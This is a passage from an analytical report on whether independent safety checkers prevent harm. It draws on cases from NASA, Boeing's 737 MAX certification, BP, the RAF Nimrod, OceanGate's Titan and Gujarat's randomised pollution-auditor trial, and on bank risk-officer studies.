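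The Navy's nuclear propulsion organisation, Naval Reactors, had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, which is longer than most disputes over a single budget last. Its contractors submit formal written recommendations that other engineers have reviewed, whereas NASA relied on slides. If nobody offers a minority opinion, its managers must look for weaknesses in the proposal themselves.

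Naval Reactors also makes the technical authority, rather than an oversight office, responsible for safety. An overseer usually has to find the flaw in a finished argument, whereas the owner of a requirement can refuse permission until the programme produces better evidence, which puts the burden of proof on the programme. Someone with this authority over the shuttle's heat protection could have declared the foam strike an anomaly and insisted on pictures.

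The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow a launch from the first design requirements until after the flight, using their own laboratories and analysis. They also write a formal letter stating whether the rocket is ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches and 14.6% for commercial ones, and credited the corporation with significantly reducing engineering errors.

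### How good is the comparison?

How strongly the fivefold difference in failure rates supports independent checking depends on the number of launches, which the board did not give. It took the percentages from a 2002 briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum. One failure in 34 launches and six in 41 would give the same percentages after rounding. With those counts, if checking made no difference, chance would put at most one of the seven failures in the group of 34 about 9% of the time. With ten times as many launches and the same failure rates, chance would be a very poor explanation.

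The launches may also have differed in ways unrelated to who checked them. Commercial companies may have flown more new rockets, which tend to fail more often on their early flights. The Air Force was launching costly military satellites, so it had reason to pay for more testing of every kind. A fairer comparison would be between similar rockets carrying similar loads, with and without an outside check.

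The shuttle's record shows how much failure rates depend on the vehicle. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch and 87 times between the two accidents. Including the two accident flights, NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1.8%. That is lower than the 2.9% for rockets that the Aerospace Corporation had checked, although the shuttle had no comparable independent check. The lower rate does not show that the shuttle's safety system was better, because NASA built the shuttle to carry people and took correspondingly greater care with it, and the two figures count slightly different kinds of failure.

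The board also chose its examples from organisations that had tried to avoid accidents and had "by and large" succeeded. It did not search for organisations that had an independent technical authority and suffered disasters anyway, so its examples cannot show how often the arrangement fails. The Navy programmes also had steady funding, experienced leaders and thorough training, so NASA could copy their technical authority without getting the same results.

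The comparison is more useful as an explanation of how independent authority works. The Navy's engineers could withhold permission and understood the design well enough to know when they should. The shuttle's safety staff had neither that power nor that understanding, as the board documented in detail.

### The remedy and its redesign

The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle. This authority would set the technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to take direct command of the shuttle's safety staff, which the Rogers Commission had sought 17 years earlier.

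NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, a post it had restored. The chief engineer issued warrants to engineers who each took charge of the requirements for a particular system or technical discipline. Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with 27 programs, analysed this arrangement with colleagues at MIT in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005). They listed the ways it could fail and built a computer simulation of how influence, workload and risk would affect one another over time.

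In most runs of the simulation, the authority kept its influence and held the risk down for a long time. In the others, it started equally well but then lost its effectiveness, and the risk rose quickly. Good early results were therefore a poor guide to whether the authority would stay effective. A growing backlog of waivers was little help as an early warning either, because it became obvious only after the risk had begun to climb. The simulation relied on its builders' assumptions about how people at NASA behave, so it could identify warning signs but could not predict the odds of failure.

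NASA later replaced the warrants with three lines of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. They run through the field centres, where most of the engineers work. This gives the authorities better access to technical knowledge but places them closer to the projects they judge than the board's plan would have. The authorities now also guide the formal dissents described earlier.

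### Two accounts of Starliner

After Columbia, Congress required the advisory panel to report every year on NASA's compliance with the board's recommendations, according to NASA's page about the panel. The most revealing test since then came in 2024, when NASA decided not to bring Starliner's two astronauts home in the damaged capsule. Panel members followed the decision closely and attended flight readiness reviews.

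In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote approvingly that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the return would be safe, instead of making dissenters prove it unsafe.

NASA's investigators reached a harsher conclusion a year later, after interviewing 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some felt they were expected to prove the Starliner capsule unsafe. One compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said witnesses routinely believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

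The investigators' account is probably closer to what the engineers experienced, because panel members mainly see formal meetings and talk to leaders. The panel was also judging a decision that had turned out well. As the empty capsule returned, another thruster failed, and the loss of one more would have killed anyone aboard. The reassuring conclusions of the panel's 1996 review of the shuttle contract had lasted only three years. Outside observers can miss a great deal if they do not speak privately to the people who do the analysis.

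NASA also had an unusually good alternative. A SpaceX Dragon capsule could bring the astronauts home, the space station had room for them to wait, and Starliner had already met the test objectives that needed a crew. Keeping them off Starliner did less harm to the programme than safety decisions often do, so the choice is weak evidence of what NASA would do if safety meant giving up the whole mission.

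The record looks worse when it is set beside the powers that the Columbia board had wanted for the shuttle's technical authority.

| Power the board recommended in 2003 | What reviewers found about Starliner |
|---|---|
| Be the only body that can waive a technical standard | The advisory panel could not tell how NASA had decided to waive a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew module, apparently without adequate data |
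| Decide what counts as an anomaly | NASA did not declare a mishap or a close call during the flight |
| Verify readiness to launch independently | NASA accepted the thruster risk without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat |

The waiver in the first row covered a set of thrusters, one of which failed on the way home. Technical authorities complained of being ignored even though they had separate funding, which the shuttle's safety staff never had.

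Schedule pressure had also persisted. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months. When a launch always seems close, managers have a constant reason to postpone any test that would take longer than the time left.

### When a contractor owns the spacecraft

NASA owned the shuttle, but it bought Starliner's flights from Boeing as a service. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) lists the root causes investigators found. NASA's hands-off contract limited its insight into the capsule's development. Boeing's systems engineering and oversight of its subcontractors were inadequate. The culture of NASA's Commercial Crew Program also put the companies' success ahead of technical rigour. Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish to have two companies that could carry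 astronauts at times overrode technical concerns.

The contract is a particular problem for a technical authority because it may not require the contractor to share its test data. An engineer may own the requirement that a thruster survive a certain temperature, but without those data the engineer has to trust the contractor's summary. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel feared that decisions about risk could shift to contractors whose interests differ from NASA's. When it asked NASA's leaders about this before the flight, they assured it that everyone understood who was responsible. During the flight, however, it was unclear how a Boeing-run meeting related to a later NASA board that wanted more analysis.

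In its report for 2025, the panel recommended that NASA's contracts give the agency enough technical insight to match its responsibility for the crew. SpaceQ quotes the panel's finding that the "services contract" mentality sometimes conflicted with NASA's accountability for risk. *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) summarises the panel's four principles for technical authority as independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders.

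NASA has since changed how it runs Starliner. At a public meeting in June 2026, panel member Kent Rominger said that the programme had clarified who does what during a mission and had set up a team to ensure there is a full plan for qualifying the propulsion system before the next flight. Boeing's mission managers now work directly with NASA's. By the time of the meeting, NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of the 28 anomalies from the 2024 flight, according to Spaceflight Now. The next Starliner flight, which will carry no crew, had no firm date, so nobody had yet tested the new arrangements in an emergency.

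### The moon landing

The panel has raised similar concerns about Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the moon. NASA is buying the lunar lander and the spacesuits under service contracts, so it has only indirect control over some of the work that keeps the crew safe. But the panel found that NASA's management of the programme had improved. A single office has run it since 2023, with one manager accountable for the whole programme, and the panel praised that manager for acting on risks instead of just recording them.

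The panel was less satisfied with the plan for Artemis III, which would have combined a new lander, new spacesuits, complex docking in orbit and a landing near the lunar south pole. In its reports for 2023 and 2024, it warned that the mission attempted too many things for the first time. In its report for 2025, it concluded that NASA could not fly the mission as planned with "appropriate margins of safety". According to SpaceQ, NASA announced major changes to Artemis two days after that report came out, though Isaacman said the agency had already been discussing them.

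The panel identified the problem about two years before NASA changed course, which gives some support to outside review. But the panel can only advise, and it had to repeat the warning in three annual reports. An internal authority with the power to withhold approval could in principle have forced an answer sooner, if it had the staff to examine the plan.

Staffing is now one of the panel's main worries. SpaceQ reports that NASA expected to have about 15,000 employees by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960, after many experienced people left. NASA says it will bring some contractors' jobs back into the civil service to restore its technical skills. In the meantime, fewer engineers are available to question what Boeing and SpaceX tell the agency. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the panel was preparing to ask Isaacman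 to re-examine Artemis IV, the mission now meant to land astronauts on the moon.

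## What do accidents in aviation, oil and submersibles add?

NASA's shuttle programme paid the safety staff who were supposed to challenge it. Boeing also paid the employees who certified its aircraft, although they legally represented the government.

### Boeing's certifying staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, must approve every new American aircraft design before anyone can sell it. It has too few specialists to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has authorised some engineers employed by manufacturers to do part of the work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a scheme it created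 in 2005, large manufacturers could appoint and manage their own certifying units.

Boeing paid and supervised the roughly 1,500 authorised representatives in its unit. The FAA office that oversaw them had 24 engineers, only six of them senior. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

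A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both schemes told The Seattle Times that engineers once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would make. The engineer said this check was gone.

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the technical experts who also served as its FAA representatives about undue pressure, and more than 520 replied. Of these, 39% had felt such pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, but knowing how is little help to someone who is afraid to report it. Only about a third of the representatives replied, so the survey may overstate or understate how common the pressure was.

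### What the representatives knew

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which make it less stable in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. This small autonomous control system relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from this sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

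The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found four occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew something important that the FAA did not.

| When | What representatives knew | What they or Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Colleagues feared that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative approved describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system |
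| 2015 to 2018 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Several representatives knew, but none told the FAA |
| 2016 | Another test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft because MCAS kept activating | A representative questioned this; Boeing found no breach of a requirement and made minor adjustments |
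| 2017 | A warning that two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing went on delivering them without telling the FAA or its customers |

Boeing disputes the first item. It told the committee that its staff had agreed to go on using the name MCAS.

The representatives could withhold approval from a design that broke a requirement, but no rule obliged them to tell the FAA about a danger the requirements didn't cover. Boeing's procedures let them contact the FAA only to clarify how to show compliance. Several raised concerns, but they could escalate them only to colleagues inside Boeing, who explained the concerns away.

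A draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had followed the regulations on MCAS. If so, the regulations were inadequate, and even a fully independent checker might have approved the design if its only job was to assess compliance.

The FAA was also an unreliable check on Boeing, even though it had no planes to sell. Its senior managers overruled their own specialists on a rudder cable in the MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. It also let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, as evidence grew that Boeing had not been fully open about MCAS. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in its certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of all the safety staff replied.

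One of the clearest warnings about Boeing's factories came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager responsible for production at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington. In the summer of 2018 he urged Boeing to stop the line because exhausted staff were falling behind, but Boeing did not stop it. Pierson wrote to the whole board in February 2019 and had received no answer when the second MAX crashed three weeks later. The committee found no evidence that factory problems contributed to either crash, but Pierson's warning shows that the utility team should also have access to an escalation path.

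Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the only manufacturer's certifying unit they examined was Boeing's. Their documents are good evidence of what Boeing's employees knew, but they cannot show whether 39% is unusually high for such a unit.

### A better unit and four missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress barred manufacturers from putting undue pressure on certifying staff or giving them work unrelated to certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) counts other duties as interference if they conflict with a representative's certifying work. In 2021 Boeing moved administration of its certifying unit away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 appointed an ombudsperson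 to advise the unit's members.

The same law required an expert panel to examine the result. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, concluded that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers outside the unit could still affect its members' salaries and layoff rankings. Some members had moved only "on paper" and still reported to their old supervisors, with little or no contact with the new ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure, and the company had no measurements showing whether the change worked.

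The panel also found that separation had made some engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with the certifying staff, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. Boeing's executives had little financial reason to put safety first, since product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

In January 2024, just before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused door opening flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. All four bolts that should have secured the plug were missing. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, reported that workers at Renton had opened the plug during assembly without making the required removal record, which would have prompted someone to check that the bolts were back in place.

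The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) blames Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers. It adds that the FAA did not make Boeing fix repeated faults in how it recorded the removal of parts.

FAA inspectors, not Boeing's certifying staff, were the last check on that aircraft, because the FAA had taken over issuing final airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. They could have kept the aircraft on the ground, but without a removal record they had no particular reason to look behind the cabin wall. Even an independent inspector with the power to stop a delivery depends on the manufacturer's records.

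The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the final certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks. The two sets of inspections had similar results, so Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA has also raised Boeing's monthly limit for the MAX from 38 to 47 aircraft over the past year (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026).

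The alternating weeks gave the FAA a direct comparison, which is rare in this field. But Boeing knew about the comparison, and similar results could mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same faults. The test also covered only finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was dangerous because of its design. The FAA now does more of the work of checking designs itself. It approved a smaller model, the MAX-7, in August 2026, and FAA (2026) reported that the agency's own staff had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

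### BP before and after 2010

The oil company BP created a strong, separate safety function after two disasters in five years. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at its Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured about 180.

The managers responsible for output and costs at BP's refinery also decided how much to spend on safety. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that BP had set targets for 25% budget cuts in 1999 and again in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. Staff warned in the refinery's 2005 safety plan that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. They could ask for money, but they could not shut down a unit while they waited for it.

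A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. It found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, which happen often enough to track. They are a poor guide to the chance that a tower will overflow. BP had thus measured and rewarded improvements in the wrong kind of safety. The panel recommended an independent monitor who would report to the board, and BP appointed one.

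The Baker panel was not asked to examine drilling. On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon rig and exploded, killing 11 people. BP had designed the well and directed the work. Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of the crew.

A few hours before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, the crew tested whether the well was sealed by lowering the pressure inside it. The readings were abnormal, but the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. According to the national commission that investigated the accident, neither BP nor Transocean, the rig's owner, had a procedure for interpreting the test, and BP did not require its supervisors to consult anyone on shore. Workers had the authority to stop the job, but they saw no reason to use it while they believed the well was sealed.

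BP had also just given its drilling engineers and its drilling operations separate reporting lines. Three days before the explosion, the manager in charge of the rig's operations complained in an email that the manager's own authority had been unclear since the change. The commission's lawyers published the email in 2011. Both groups were responsible for drilling the well, so the change did not separate performance from safety, but it shows the danger of changing reporting lines without deciding who may approve what.

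In September 2010 BP announced a safety and operational risk function whose head reported to the chief executive. The function placed its own specialists in the operating businesses and could intervene in any of BP's technical work. This resembles the arrangement that seemed the best starting point for the mine, in which embedded engineers report through a separate safety line. BP also told employees that in the last quarter of that year their performance bonuses would depend only on safety.

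BP's annual reports later showed a 73% fall in "tier 1" process safety events, the most serious class of leaks and other losses of containment. The count went from 74 in each of 2010 and 2011 to 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013.

The new function may explain part of the improvement, but BP was also selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets to pay for the spill. In 2013 it sold Texas City and another large refinery, and a company with fewer plants will have fewer leaks. A comparison of the same sites before and after 2010 would be more informative. The reform also did not end fatal accidents. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at a refinery BP operated in Ohio.

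### An independent adviser who did not read the reports

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto an air pipe that was very hot, in a cramped bay near the wing. The pipe had been dangerously close to the fuel system for decades.

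A safety case completed the year before should have identified this danger. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, analysed the hazards. The Ministry of Defence project team that managed the Nimrod fleet commissioned the work, and QinetiQ, a separate defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. On paper, QinetiQ met the strictest grade of independence in the engineering standards, because it had its own management and resources.

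*The Nimrod Review*, written for the government by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave and published in October 2009, called the safety case a "lamentable job". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, often with only a vague note that more work was needed. When it presented the results in 2004, it did not point this out and gave the impression that it had finished.

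QinetiQ was supposed to catch such omissions. According to Haddon-Cave, it never clarified its role, did not read the relevant reports, and asked no searching questions at the meeting where BAE Systems presented its work. It then supported the project team's decision to accept that work. Refusing would have been simple, and would have shown the ministry that more than two-thirds of the hazards needed attention.

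Nearly everyone involved believed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way of documenting what they already knew, so it was natural to hurry through the hazards and file the result. QinetiQ had separate management but shared the assumption, so it did not give the ministry an independent judgement. They still believed the aircraft was safe after a hot-air pipe burst in another Nimrod in November 2004, while the work was still going on.

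The project team's leader was responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, but also had to keep the fleet available and meet savings targets. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that managed military equipment had been told to cut its costs by a fifth. One former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that the way to get promoted had changed from mastering airworthiness in the 1990s to mastering budgets by 2004. The adviser also worked for this team, and a warning that the safety case was unfinished would have given its client more work and expense.

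The ministry retired these Nimrods in March 2010 and the next month opened the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator inside the ministry. The ministry also made named senior commanders personally responsible for the risk to life in the aircraft they operate, which is a form of risk acceptance. Haddon-Cave wanted later safety cases to be shorter and the aircraft's operators to write more of each one. Advisers would then have less to read, and operators would be more likely to notice if a safety case described their aircraft wrongly.

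### The company that dismissed its critic

OceanGate, a small American company, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. In June 2023 Titan imploded during a dive and killed all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, who had founded the company and was both its chief executive and the vessel's pilot.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan in January 2018 and reported serious concerns, including about its carbon-fibre hull. The company dismissed him within days. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025) describes the lawsuit as one of the ways the company intimidated employees who raised alarms. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Lochridge testified at a public hearing in 2024 that an accident had been "inevitable".

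After a two-year investigation, U.S. Coast Guard investigators concluded that better design, certification, maintenance and inspection could have prevented the Titan submersible accident (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). They also found that Titan's operator, OceanGate, had a toxic workplace culture and used the threat of dismissal to keep safety concerns quiet. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, had received repeated warnings, according to Deliso (2025) in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*.

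As a kind of safety monitor, OceanGate fitted Titan's hull with sensors that recorded strain and the sounds of breaking fibres. The company argued that they would give warning before the hull failed. After a dive in July 2022, the people aboard heard a loud bang, and the strain readings changed on later dives. The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that OceanGate should have analysed these data and acted on them. Instead, it took Titan back to the Titanic the next year. No employee had both the job of interpreting the readings and the power to cancel a dive, and Lochridge's dismissal had shown that anyone who tried to cancel one might be fired.

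Nobody had independently certified the hull, so an outside check might have worked. But the workplace safety agency did not properly follow up the 2018 complaint or coordinate with the Coast Guard. According to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*, investigators thought a proper response might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic trips. The company stopped operating after the accident, so the lasting changes will have to come from the Coast Guard, to which many of the 17 recommendations apply.

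### Which of these organisations had really separated the jobs?

Separation gives the safety side power only if that side can block a decision on its own judgement and the people it blocks do not control its pay or contract.

| Organisation and period | Who answered for performance | Who answered for safety | What the safety side could stop | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanGate, 2018 to 2023 | The chief executive | The chief executive, after dismissing the main critic | Nothing | None |
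| BP, Texas City, to 2005 | Refinery managers | The same managers, with safety staff advising | Nothing without the managers' agreement | None |
| BP, Macondo well, 2010 | BP's drilling managers | The same managers and the rig's crew | A job whose danger someone recognised | None |
| Boeing, design of the MAX, to 2017 | Programme managers | Representatives whom Boeing paid | Designs that broke a written requirement | On paper |
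| Nimrod safety case, to 2005 | The ministry's project team | The same team, with an adviser it had hired | The adviser could refuse its support | On paper |
| Boeing, finished MAX aircraft, 2019 to 2025 | Factory managers | FAA inspectors | Any delivery | With power |
| BP, after 2010 | Business managers | A safety function under the chief executive | Any technical activity | With power |

The first five rows are consistent with the argument for separating the jobs and giving the safety side real authority. The sixth shows that authority alone can fail. Inspectors with power over every delivery released an aircraft without its bolts because they lacked information. In most of the other cases, the safety side had the information it needed. Boeing's representatives and Lochridge knew about serious dangers but could not act on them. QinetiQ could easily have learned about the unfinished hazards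 and had enough standing to object, but it did not read the documents.

### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators write reports of this kind about organisations that had accidents. They seldom study accident-free organisations in the same depth, so nobody knows how many companies have certifying staff like Boeing's, or advisers like QinetiQ, and operate safely for decades.

Suppose 1,000 companies run dangerous machines. In 900 of them separation is weak or absent, and in the other 100 the safety team has real power. If every company has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, however it arranges its teams, the expected number of disasters is nine a year in the first group and one in the second. Someone who read only the accident reports would find weak or absent separation in 90% of them and might wrongly conclude that this caused the disasters.

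If real power halved the risk instead, weak separation would appear in about 95% of the reports. The chance that five randomly chosen disasters would all come from the first group is 59% if power makes no difference and 76% if it halves the risk. The accidents in the first five rows of the table are therefore almost useless for estimating how much separation helps. For that, researchers would need to know how many companies use each arrangement.

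Hindsight is as much a problem here as in the Columbia investigation. The Texas City refinery's prediction of a death within 12 to 18 months is chilling because it came true. Other refineries may have made similar predictions and had no deaths, either because the predictions were wrong or because somebody acted on them.

Accident reports are much better at disproving a general claim than at proving one. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can be unsound even with a legally separate adviser, and the missing bolts show that the power to refuse a certificate doesn't guarantee a sound aircraft. The reports can also explain how a check failed, often in the words of the people who were there, so a company can look for the same weaknesses in its own arrangements.

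Successful safety checks leave less dramatic evidence than accidents do. If one of Boeing's representatives refused to approve a dangerous part in 2014, Boeing probably redesigned it without passengers hearing about it. A regulator could collect such refusals from several manufacturers, with their reasons and outcomes, and compare units with different reporting lines.

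## Do experiments and statistical studies find that independent checkers prevent harm?

Experiments can provide the comparison group that accident reports lack. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator let economists change the rules for auditors at some factories and keep the existing rules at others. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the result in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

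Since 1996 a court order had required plants with a high potential for pollution to be audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had some safeguards. For example, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

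### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it could negotiate | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
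| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
| What accuracy earned | Nothing extra | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well the readings matched the repeats |

The central fund meant that auditors no longer depended on the plants for money. Random assignment made their careers independent too, because a lenient auditor could no longer expect the plant to hire them again. In addition to this independence, the repeat readings and the bonus made auditors answer to somebody else for their accuracy. If an auditor invented one reading at each of ten plants, the colleges had about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those readings (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

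### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old rules. The legal limit for soot and dust from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit, including 73% that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. Evidently many auditors had made up figures just below the limit.

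Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

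When the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. They had good reason to think those readings were real, since the same plants had bad records.

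The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old rules and less than 3 percentage points higher under the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution, but seldom by enough to meet the limit.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest reports thus changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. A safety team that measures accurately but cannot stop anything should expect to have less effect on behaviour.

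### Which change mattered?

The trial does not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers had too few plants to test each one separately. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, since reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the others when it began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else that season could have caused the rise. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

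The four changes probably depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won more work, despite the repeat readings. If the fee had stayed at 24,000 rupees, randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded to do the work. A company that only gives its safety team a separate budget therefore cannot count on getting Gujarat's results.

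Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams within a credit rating agency, a company that grades how likely borrowers are to repay. The surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded ratings team, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency did not assign staff to the teams at random, so the surveillance team may have been more accurate for reasons unrelated to its distance from sales.

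### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks offer a larger sample of in-house checkers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They scored each company's risk function every year from 1994 to 2009.

Four parts of the score measure whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measure whether the board's risk committee had an outside director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average. The score therefore measures rank and activity but only partly measures independence, and it doesn't cover whom the risk officer reported to.

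The measure of losses was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. This averaged 4.7%. Banks whose scores were one standard deviation higher had losses that were between 5% and 13% smaller, depending on the statistical method. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

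The study found weaker evidence that banks with high scores held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, which a powerful risk officer might be expected to keep off the books. They seemed to hold fewer at first, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed more fully for bank size.

The individual parts of the score also had weaker links to losses than the combined score. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight was significantly linked to losses on its own, so it is hard to advise a bank on which part to copy. *Modeling the Relation of Bank Governance and Risk Management*, an Auburn University dissertation, repeats earlier researchers' work, then searches a larger set of variables for a more effective index.

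### Did the officers make the banks careful?

A cautious bank may avoid large losses and give its risk officer a high rank even if the officer did not cause the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, so their attitude to risk seems to have persisted despite their losses.

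The overall score was still linked to smaller losses when each bank was compared with itself over time, so permanent differences in caution between banks cannot explain the link. A change in a bank's caution still could, for example if a new chief executive sold risky assets and promoted the risk officer in the same year.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would affect a bank's risk function but not its appetite for risk. They used the average improvement in risk functions at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000 to predict each bank's own score from 2001 onwards, and found that higher predicted scores still went with smaller losses. This method works only if whatever led those banks to improve had no other effect on later losses. But Congress loosened the restrictions on banks in 1999, and large and small banks may have used their new freedom differently.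 Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that both explanations matter and that separating them is very difficult.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

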